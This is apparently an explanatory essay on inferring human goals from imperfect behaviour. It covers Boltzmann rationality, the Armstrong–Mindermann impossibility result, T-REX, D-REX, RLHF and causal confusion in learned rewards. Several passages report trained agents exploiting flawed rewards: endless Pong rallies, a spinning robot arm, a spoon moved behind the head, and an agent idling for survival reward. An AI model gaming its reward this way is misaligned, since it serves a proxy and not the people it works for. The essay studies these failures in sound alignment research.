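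These experiments all gave the model the goal. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model which cannot explain people's behaviour when given their goal cannot infer the goal from behaviour alone, but they left that inference to later work. The example of the habitual driver suggests how the inference might change. Over 100 mornings, the driver goes through town 73 times and by the river 27 times. The standard model treats these as 100 separate choices, so at β = 1 it favours "town is better by 1" over "river is better by 1" by a factor of e⁷³⁻²⁷, or about 10²⁰. If the model instead assumes that the driver chose a policy once, based on its average reward per morning, the factor is only about e⁰·⁷³⁻⁰·²⁷ ≈ 1.6, and more mornings of the same kind barely raise it. The evidence still favours the wrong goal, but so weakly that a single remark from the driver about the new road could outweigh it.

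Laidlaw and Dragan's Boltzmann policy distribution keeps the central assumption of the older Boltzmann rationality model, that people are close to optimal with high probability. They concede that both models may work poorly for someone who is very far from optimal, but they found the Overcooked players good enough for the policy distribution to be useful.

### People who are still learning

A person's mistakes may also change with practice. Someone who has just subscribed to a film service might try every genre before finding that they like thrillers, and a system that assumed the early choices reflected settled preferences would misjudge their taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer from such a person when it sees their choices but not how much they enjoyed them, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*.

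The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can do well by assuming that the learner's last choice is the best one. If the reward for each choice lies between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most the learner's plus 1. This guarantees that the observer will do almost as well as the learner, but not that it will do better.

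The observer also cannot learn how the learner values the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner who always picks the same thing. Suppose two diners order the soup every night. One loves soup and hates everything else, while the other likes all the dishes equally. Neither has any regret and they order the same meals, so no algorithm can tell them apart, and an AI would not know what to order for either of them if the soup ran out.

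Inference works better when the person observed is a learner who follows the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that become accurate over time. Such a person still chooses worse options now and then, and how often they choose each option shows how much they value it. The observer can therefore estimate the rewards by counting the choices and applying the formula in reverse. Suppose a viewer picks between thrillers and comedies at random for 10 evenings, then settles into choosing thrillers 73% of the time. After 20 evenings, thrillers will make up about 61.5% of the choices, which implies a reward difference of 0.47 at β = 1. After 1,000 evenings, the implied difference will be 0.98, close to the true value of 1. An AI could then choose a thriller every time and do better than the viewer, who still mistakenly chooses a comedy 27% of the time.

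Small, random mistakes are useful to an observer, because a person who never made any would reveal only their favourite option. But the proof holds only if the learner's estimates converge on the truth, so it covers a driver who slowly discovers that the river road is better, but not one who never does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the Boltzmann formula is a poor model of limited human reasoning. A person who followed it exactly would need to estimate the value of every option perfectly and then choose among them partly at random.

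Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object more broadly that most research on learning from human feedback treats people as noisy but unbiased. They want models to account for differences between individuals, since an expert can give a near-optimal demonstration and a novice often can't. They also want models to reflect the context, because a doctor may judge an AI's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant does, and to allow for changes in a person's knowledge, energy and motivation. Their position paper lists research questions but doesn't propose a model. They acknowledge that simple models persist because they make learning tractable, and that realistic ones would probably make it harder. Four years later, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the goals of people whose rationality is limited.

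Some of what Lindner and El-Assady ask for would fit within the Boltzmann formula. Each person could have their own β, which could rise with practice and fall with tiredness or in unfamiliar situations. That would help with the shopper who is careful about detergent and careless about mortgages, but not with the habitual driver, because no positive β makes the worse route the more common choice. To infer the driver's goal, the AI needs an error model that includes the habit, and it can't get that model from the count of trips.

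## Can an AI tell people's mistakes from their preferences?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI that doesn't assume an error model can't learn one together with the reward function from behaviour alone, however much it observes.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. A pair fits the person if

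*p*(*R*) = π,

where π is the policy the person actually follows. The AI knows π completely, as in Christiano's lookup table, and has to work out which pair is the right one.

Take a driver who goes through town every morning, when the only alternative is the river road. All these pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward for town | Reward for river | Best route for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the route with the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Town |
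| Picks the route with the lower reward | 0 | 1 | River |
| Takes the town route whatever the rewards | 0 | 1 | River |
| Takes the town route whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Either |

The general proof uses the planner in the last two rows. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

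Watching the driver in other situations doesn't help, because a perfectly anti-rational person behaves in every environment exactly like a perfectly rational person who wants the opposite. Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are milder. Some are harmless (doubling every reward leaves the same choices best), and others disappear once the AI has watched an optimal person in enough environments.

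An AI in this position has no strategy that guarantees a small loss. If the reward for each route could be anything from −1 to 1, the most the AI could lose by choosing badly is 2. It risks that loss if it always takes the same route. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and no other strategy gives a better guarantee. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general theorem that in any environment, whatever the AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

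### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, but that gives them little reason to reject the perfectly anti-rational commuter. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward function. By that measure, the anti-rational commuter is hardly more complicated than the rational one, because a programmer can convert one description into the other by adding a minus sign to each part of the pair.

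Some wrong explanations of a person's behavior may even be shorter than the right one. One of them gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward. Describing it takes little more than describing the person's policy, which any explanation that fits the behavior must be able to produce. It implies that the person never makes a mistake, so an AI that accepted it would go back to imitating the person exactly.

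The right explanation has to include details of human error, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make the explanation longer, though they don't prove this part. They also concede that the length of an explanation, written as a program, depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation was the shortest, but they would have to know that explanation first.

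The paper concludes that the AI needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that it can't deduce these assumptions from observation. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else has made a mistake.

Looking inside the decision process might also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a poker hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but her opponent Bob has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The call fits both goals, even though they are opposites here. If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner. But we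 would still have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" really represented that, and a brain doesn't have named variables.

### Learning biases from simulated people

The weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out anti-rational commuters. Ordinary biases are harder to rule out. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, but a student who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later could have behaved in the same way. An AI that wrongly attributed the delay to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night,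 and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn such biases from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so the AI couldn't invent a new planner for each one. Because this still allows anti-rational people, they also assumed either that the AI knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

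The tasks were mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One simulated person saw only nearby rewards. Another set out for a large reward but gave in to a smaller one on the way, and a third foresaw this temptation and took a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. A fourth was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and a fifth was underconfident. An optimal planner made six demonstrators, and adding a version of each with Boltzmann noise made twelve.

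In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 demonstrations to predict actions from the maze and its rewards. For 1,000 other demonstrations, an algorithm then adjusted the rewards until the network's predictions matched the person's actions. In the near-optimal version, the network first learned to copy an optimal planner. The algorithm then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 biased demonstrations.

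The score was the reward that an optimal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred goals, as a share of the maximum:

| How the AI modelled people | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed they were optimal | 67% |
| Assumed they were Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned their planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned their planner, starting from an optimal one | about 86% |
| Learned their planner with no such start | about 0% |

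The last row is roughly what we would expect from the impossibility result. The gains from learning were also smaller than they look, because a neural network only approximates planning. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planning algorithm scored 98%, against 86–87% for the learned planners. It also beat them on the two noiseless demonstrators who faced temptation, although it wrongly treated both as near-optimal. But over all twelve demonstrators it averaged only 72%. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, an AI would need to combine learning from data with what researchers already know about human biases.

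All the demonstrators were simulated, and each kept the same bias in every maze. Real people probably have different habits in different kinds of tasks, so an AI may learn little about a person's mistakes with money from their blunders at chess.

### Mistaken beliefs and missing options

Someone can plan perfectly and still look irrational to an observer who is wrong about what that person knows or can do. Steinhardt and Evans give several cases besides the traveller and the closed café. If an AI wrongly believes that a person can take an action, it may infer that they strongly prefer not to. For example, it may infer that a wheelchair user who goes the long way round a flight of steps prefers the longer route. People may also know more than the AI assumes. A driver might avoid a bridge because a friend has just called to say it is closed.

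Several different mistakes, or a preference, could sometimes explain the same action. A person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of its side effects. An AI that sees only key presses might infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to keep resetting them. It may also be unclear what counts as a choice. If a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, a video shows the blow but not the mental process behind it, which we would need to know to judge whether the blow reflects the pilot's values.

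One way to tell mistakes from preferences is to model people's false beliefs. Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that people act almost optimally for the world as they imagine it. Someone who hits a tennis ball into the net presumably wanted it to go over and misjudged how it would fly. Their algorithm infers which beliefs about the physics would make people's actions sensible in tasks with known goals. It then uses those beliefs to infer people's goals in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because any action would make sense if the person believed that every action led straight to the goal.

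Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. The inferred physics explained their actions better than the real physics did, so the software could work out where each player was trying to go and adjust the controls to take them there.

People also act before they have thought everything through. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues) models someone who searches for a plan up to a limited budget, carries out the partial plan and then thinks again. In one of its puzzles, a player who wants a blue gem uses up a key to get closer to it, without realising that the gem requires two other keys. The plan fails, but the algorithm still infers that the player wanted the blue gem. The algorithm needs a list of possible goals, the rules of the puzzle and an assumption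 about how the player searches.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, apply a similar idea to forgetting. A simulated user sees an object in one room of a maze and must remember it to choose the right exit. Their algorithm needed fewer than 100 steps to estimate how badly the user's memory decayed. That estimate would help an assistant decide whether to offer a hint or tell the user where to go. The algorithm was given the maze and the general form of the forgetting, and had to learn only how severe it was.

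### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

A bias that the AI understands can reveal more about a person's preferences than perfect rationality would. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver merging into traffic. A driver who planned far enough ahead merged between two other cars regardless of how much they cared about speed, so an observer could not tell how much they cared. An observer could tell with a short-sighted driver, who swerved off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared a lot about speed and merged if they cared less.

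Watching the far-sighted driver removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about which of four possible reward functions was correct, while watching the most short-sighted driver removed about half. In small random environments, behaviour with any of seven of the eight biases that Chan and colleagues simulated could reveal more about the reward function than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer knew the bias and its strength.

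The same biases badly misled the observer when it mistook them for random error. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality will infer that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more. In some of the simulations, an observer that made this assumption did worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

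In simulations by Chan and colleagues, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better for a simulated short-sighted person than assuming random error. The researchers used simulations because an experimenter can't choose a volunteer's biases or check the inferred goals against the true ones. The results therefore show how much the right error model would help, but not how to find it for a real person.

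### How much does a slightly wrong model cost?

No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model can distort the goals an AI infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions can vary continuously, as a steering angle can, the AI's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true policy and the inferred reward can still be wildly wrong.

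The proof changes the person's policy only at the exact actions in the data. If the data include a steering angle of 12.3 degrees, it makes that angle far more likely than nearby angles. The spike can be so narrow that it hardly changes the policy as a whole, but the AI's inference depends entirely on how likely the recorded actions were. Hong and colleagues consider such an adversarial construction unlikely in practice.

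They also proved a reassuring result for policies that respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never switch them to vanilla. The formal condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with a curvature of at least *c*. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

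(2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, between the person's real choices and the model's predictions for the true reward.

For the habitual driver, this guarantee is too weak to ensure that the AI infers the right preference. The river road is better by 1, so the model predicts that the driver will take it 73% of the time, but the driver takes it only 27% of the time. The divergence is 0.46. If the true difference in reward could be anything from −1 to 1, *c* is about 0.197, and the squared error can be as large as 4.7. The actual squared error is 4, since the AI infers −1 instead of 1. The theorem would guarantee the right sign only if the divergence were below about 0.1. It is therefore useful when the AI's model of people is nearly right, but not when the model leaves out a strong habit.

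In experiments with simulated biases, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model of human behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model from near-optimal play towards a policy that imitated these players, its estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved.

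The reward in these tests was a single unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The theorems also assume that the correct human model would identify one correct reward, so they don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of finding that model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

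### Discounting answers that look biased

RLHF has the same problem when people's comparisons are biased. Psychologists have told people about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. Most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. A reward model trained on their answers would learn to score the wrong answer higher.

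Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own rationality parameter:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*))).

*D* now stands for an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold θ is the value of *D* at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, so a choice with a 20% chance of bias had a β of 0.998 and one with a 60% chance had a β of 0.002. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model, so the model learns mostly from the remaining comparisons. The method doesn't infer what a biased person really wanted.

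The main dataset had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases, with each question reduced to a correct answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated the human comparisons, usually with three favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to train the language model Mistral 7B. Before this training, Mistral 7B chose the correct answer 42.4% of the time.

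| Comparisons favouring the correct and the biased answer | Correct after training with β fixed at 1 | Correct after training with the judge's β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β, and random ones, did no better than 1 when biased comparisons outnumbered correct ones by three to one.

The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. The judge, another version of Mistral 7B, could pick out the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, but only after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the biases on which it systematically chose the wrong answer, and reversed its verdicts on those. Compared with a fixed β, the trained model gained over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, and at most one point on the four where the judge was close to guessing.

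When three in four comparisons favour the wrong answer, something other than the comparisons must be steering the model towards the right one. The experiment shows that an AI can use its existing knowledge of psychology to overrule people, but not that it can discover their biases from their choices. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since the judge could also discount a preference that someone really holds. The risk seems greatest when there is no correct answer to check the judge against.

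Every way around the impossibility result needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Shah and colleagues had to know either the goals of some tasks or that people were near-optimal, and Reddy and colleagues also relied on known goals. Chan and colleagues, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues had to know what kind of limitation they were looking for in order to learn from a bias or a failed plan. Horter and colleagues needed a judge that could already recognise the bias, and anyone who read Alice's code would need to know what its variables meant. Known goals are probably the easiest of these to get, because an experimenter can tell volunteers where to land a spacecraft. But knowing those goals helps an AI infer unknown ones only if people make the same mistakes when pursuing goals of their own.

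## Is it enough that people can tell better work from worse?

A recording of someone's behaviour doesn't show which actions were mistakes, but the person can often say which of two attempts went better. Someone who cooks badly may still know which of two soups tastes better. If an AI can work out from such judgements what makes a soup good, it might make one better than any the person has cooked or tasted.

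### Turning comparisons into a reward function

Researchers usually fit a reward function to comparisons by treating each one as a Boltzmann choice between two attempts, A and B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*R*(A)) / (exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(*R*(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, with β set to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings. The gap between two rewards predicts which attempt a person will choose, just as the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. For an attempt with many steps, *R* is the total reward over the steps.

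Training looks for the reward function that makes people's answers most probable, by minimising the loss

*L* = −Σ ln P(preferred attempt beats the other), summed over all comparisons.

Suppose a robot walks one metre in its first attempt, two in its second and three in its third, and someone ranks the attempts by distance. If the reward is *w* times the distance, the loss over the three comparisons is 4.75 at *w* = −1, 2.08 at *w* = 0 and 0.75 at *w* = 1. Training will therefore make *w* positive. Any positive *w* gives a ten-metre walk more reward than a three-metre one, so the AI can learn to walk ten metres without any example of a robot doing so.

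The ranking is also evidence against a reward of zero everywhere. Under that reward, any demonstration would be optimal, but each comparison would be equally likely to go either way.

### Learning from twelve bad games

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method built on this idea. For each of eight Atari video games, the researchers recorded twelve games by a partly trained AI player and ranked them by score, giving 66 comparisons. A neural network learned a reward function from thousands of pairs of excerpts, with each excerpt ranked by the game it came from. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives so the network couldn't read them off the screen. They then trained a new player to maximise the learned reward.

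They also repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers. Six workers compared each pair of games, and the researchers used the most common answer, dropping pairs where the answers tied or the most common one was "not sure".

| Game | Best of the twelve games | T-REX, ranked by score | Workers' comparisons that were right | T-REX, ranked by workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
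| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

T-REX beat the best recorded playthrough in seven of the eight games when it was given correct rankings, and in five when it was given the workers' rankings. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run probably did worse. The Q*bert score was also partly luck. The learned reward was a poor guide to which playthroughs were better, but the trained player found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which didn't happen in any of the recorded playthroughs.

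The share of correct comparisons doesn't predict the results well. The method succeeded on Beam Rider with 63% of comparisons correct but failed on Pong with 80%. It probably matters which comparisons are wrong, since confusing two almost equal attempts does less harm than ranking a terrible one above a good one. In a separate test with a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15% of pairs, but the researchers created these errors by swapping neighbouring attempts in a correct ranking, so the attempts confused were of similar quality. Like the Boltzmann formula it comes from, the Bradley–Terry loss can tolerate random errors only if people pick the better attempt more often than the worse one.

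Most of the demonstrations came from AI players, but Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human novices, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best novice at Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored nothing at Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and did worse than the best novice at Ms Pacman. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals, and a few ranked recordings may not show how the goals fit together.

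The quality of the demonstrations limited T-REX's performance on simulated robots. When a two-legged "half-cheetah" crawled at most 12.5 units in the recordings, T-REX learned a similar but faster crawl that covered 46.9. With better recordings, the best of which covered 89.9 units, it reached 143.4. A robot trained on the true reward reached 199.1. With a four-legged "ant", T-REX covered only 7.3 units, although the best demonstration had covered 54.6.

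The researchers also tried ranking the robots' attempts by when they happened, assuming that a learner gets better with practice. In most cases, the results were about as good as with correct rankings. This suggests that an AI could sometimes learn to beat a novice by watching the novice improve, without anyone judging the attempts.

### Making the rankings by adding noise

People may not even need to rank the attempts. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduced D-REX, which makes its own ranking. It trains an imitator on the demonstrations, then replaces a growing share of the imitator's actions with random ones. It labels the less random attempts as better and passes all the ranked attempts to T-REX. In the Atari experiments, the share of random actions rose in five steps from 2% to 100%.

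D-REX assumes that the demonstrator does better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the imitator worse. In a simplified analysis with many possible actions, an imitator that chooses the best action with probability *b* will, when a share ε of its actions are random, choose a worse one with probability

1 − *b*(1 − ε).

If *b* is 0.4, the imitator is wrong 60% of the time without noise, 80% of the time when half its actions are random, and almost always when they are all random. The ranking is still correct even though the imitator is wrong more than half the time at every noise level.

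The driver who takes the worse road on 73% of mornings breaks this assumption, because choosing at random would be better. A bad habit can also mislead D-REX when the demonstrator is competent overall. For example, a courier might drive safely but always make a needless detour. Random actions would cause crashes and also make the detour less common. D-REX would rank the trips correctly because of the crashes, but the learned reward might favour the detour as well as the safe driving. A person who ranked trips with and without the detour could correct this, but D-REX has no such information.

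D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks (two with simulated robots and seven Atari games). The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. To check whether D-REX had learned more than how to stay alive, the researchers trained other players on a reward of one point per time step. These players beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, but scored almost nothing in Enduro and Seaquest, two games in which D-REX had beaten it. Some of D-REX's gains may therefore have come from games in which staying alive leads to a high score.

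The researchers also had to add some knowledge of their own. In early versions, the player sometimes sat at the start screen collecting a small reward for every moment it stayed alive. They stopped this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking those recordings last.

### How bad must the teacher be?

A perfect teacher leaves no room for improvement, and a nearly perfect one leaves room only for an AI with a very accurate reward function. Theorem 1 of the D-REX paper guarantees that the AI will do better than the average demonstration if

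*J*(π\*) − *J*(*D*) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

Here *J*(π\*) is the true return (total discounted reward) of the best possible policy, and *J*(*D*) is the average true return of the demonstrations. ‖ε‖ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and γ is the discount factor. The policy-mismatch term, ε_Φ, measures how differently the learned and optimal policies behave. The theorem assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

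Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learned reward is wrong by at most 0.01 in each state. Then

2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2,

so the guarantee requires demonstrations more than 2 units of return below the optimum, even before counting the mismatch term. The factor of 2 appears because the learned reward may be 0.01 too low everywhere the best policy goes and 0.01 too high everywhere the AI goes. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up these errors over time. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible return is 100, and a shortfall of 2 is small. With an error of 0.1 per state, the required shortfall rises to 20.

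If training finds the best policy for the learned reward, that policy earns at least as much learned reward as the truly optimal one. We can then drop the mismatch term, so the bound depends only on the reward error.

Worse teachers are therefore easier to beat, if the reward error stays the same. But the error may be larger with worse teachers, because poor demonstrations rarely reach the situations that good behaviour leads to, and ‖ε‖ covers every state, including those nobody has visited. The condition is also sufficient but not necessary, so an AI may beat a teacher who fails to meet it.

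Brown and colleagues also estimated how fast comparisons narrow down the reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each correct comparison of two random attempts rules out about half of the remaining wrong weightings, so seven comparisons rule out about 99% of them. An optimal demonstration can reveal much less about the reward, as with the diners who always ordered the soup.

### Knowing only which direction is better

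People may not need to rank whole attempts if they can say which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each written so that more of it is better. The AI knows these directions but not the weights. It chooses the policy that does best, relative to the expert, under the least favourable weights:

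max over policies of min over *w* of *w* · (μ(policy) − μ(expert)).

μ lists the expected discounted total of each feature, and the weights *w* can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose an expert driver scores 6 for speed and 4 for safety. A policy that scores 7 and 5 beats the expert by 1 however speed and safety are weighted. A policy that scores 9 and 3 might be better still, but it would be worse than the expert if only safety counted, so the AI chooses the first policy. The AI can always tie with the expert by copying, so its policy is never worse than the expert's, apart from errors in estimation and computation.

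Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and ignored collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times a second. The AI drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The AI learned to drive at medium speed without doing either, but it did the same with no expert, so its good driving in this case came from what the researchers had told it about the features rather than from the expert.

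If nobody knows whether a feature is good or bad, the AI can include both the feature and its negative. But Syed and Schapire show that if it does this for every feature, it goes back to mimicking the expert, because any difference from the expert might be a change for the worse. The method also needs a complete list of the features that matter, because an AI told only about speed, collisions and leaving the road has no reason to avoid frightening its passengers.

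### Asking for comparisons during training

RLHF avoids the need for such a list by collecting comparisons while the AI learns. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, and the name RLHF came later. In the version Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, the policy keeps training while people compare examples of its behaviour and the reward function is refitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, so new comparisons cover the AI's latest behaviour.

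The system trained several reward functions and selected the pairs on which the functions disagreed most for people to compare, though in some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. Besides the human comparisons, the backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice. *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) also describes a reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip.

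An AI can learn more from human comparisons than from a game's own score. In Enduro, a driving game, an AI that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns points to learn from. Human raters favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the AI trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the score with the same algorithm.

T-REX and RLHF require different kinds of human competence. With T-REX, people only have to rank poor attempts, but the learned reward has to stay accurate for much better ones. With RLHF, people see new behaviour as the AI improves, so the reward function doesn't have to extrapolate as far. But they have to keep judging correctly even after the AI becomes better at the task than they are.

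### When every ranking is right and the reward is wrong

Correct rankings don't guarantee a correct reward function, because many reward functions can fit the same comparisons but assign different rewards to behaviour that the comparisons didn't cover.

In an early example, Christiano and colleagues trained an AI to play Pong, a simple form of table tennis. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once the feedback stops, the reward function must extrapolate to situations that nobody has judged, and can overestimate their value. T-REX's reward function for Pong also came to favour long games without a clear winner. Among players who lose badly, the better ones probably keep the ball in play for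 longer. A reward for long rallies would then rank all their games correctly, but it is a poor goal for a player who could win.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure systematically. They simulated robot arms on three separate tasks, which were reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. For each task, a program generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, so the comparisons contained no human error. The researchers then fitted a reward function to the comparisons and trained a policy on it.

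| Task | New comparisons the learned reward got right | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The failure came from the learned rewards rather than the training that followed. In the reaching task, the learned reward scored the failed policy at 45.0 and the successful one at 3.4.

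The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In nearly all the recorded attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. Suppose we measure its position as +10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −20 cm behind the head. The reward should fall as the spoon gets further from 0, but a reward that rises as the number gets smaller puts almost all the recorded attempts in the same order. The robot that maximised this second reward moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

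The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. In the recordings, higher speeds went with slightly higher rewards. Spinning took the arm to speeds far outside the recorded range, where this small error in the learned reward became enormous. Researchers call such mistakes causal confusion, because the learned reward depends on something that accompanies good behaviour without making it good.

These failures occurred even though the AI didn't have to exceed the best attempts in the data. Tien and colleagues made their recordings by adding different amounts of noise to an expert policy, so the data already contained successful feeding and reaching. The learned rewards failed on behaviour that was merely unfamiliar, and training on a reward tends to push an AI towards such behaviour wherever the reward is too high. Testing the reward on more comparisons of the same kind would not have revealed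 the problem, because they would also lack the unfamiliar behaviour.

Random errors in the comparisons made the problem worse, even when the reward function's test accuracy stayed high. This makes T-REX's tolerance of a 15% error rate less reassuring. A reward function learned from noisy comparisons may rank familiar attempts well but lead the AI to behave worse when it explores.

Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching arm but didn't fix the feeding robot, which was misled by a relevant input, the position of the spoon. The scratching robot still failed after the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs and gave it more data, a larger network, perfect comparisons and all the information that determined the true reward. It improved greatly only when they added an input that directly indicated a successful scratch. In another experiment, they penalised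 the AI for straying from the recorded behaviour, but it learned to exploit the penalty too and performed even worse.

Reward functions for language models can have the same fault. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gives the example of a mathematics answer whose predicted reward changes with its length, even though the solution is no better. Designers can correct for length once they know it affects the reward, but *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that there may be many misleading features and that they may be unknown.

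People could also give a reason with each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) uses such reasons to tie the reward to the feature that mattered, and reports that this significantly reduced causal confusion. But giving a reason requires more of the teacher than ranking does, because a bad cook who can pick the better soup may not know whether the salt or the stock made the difference.

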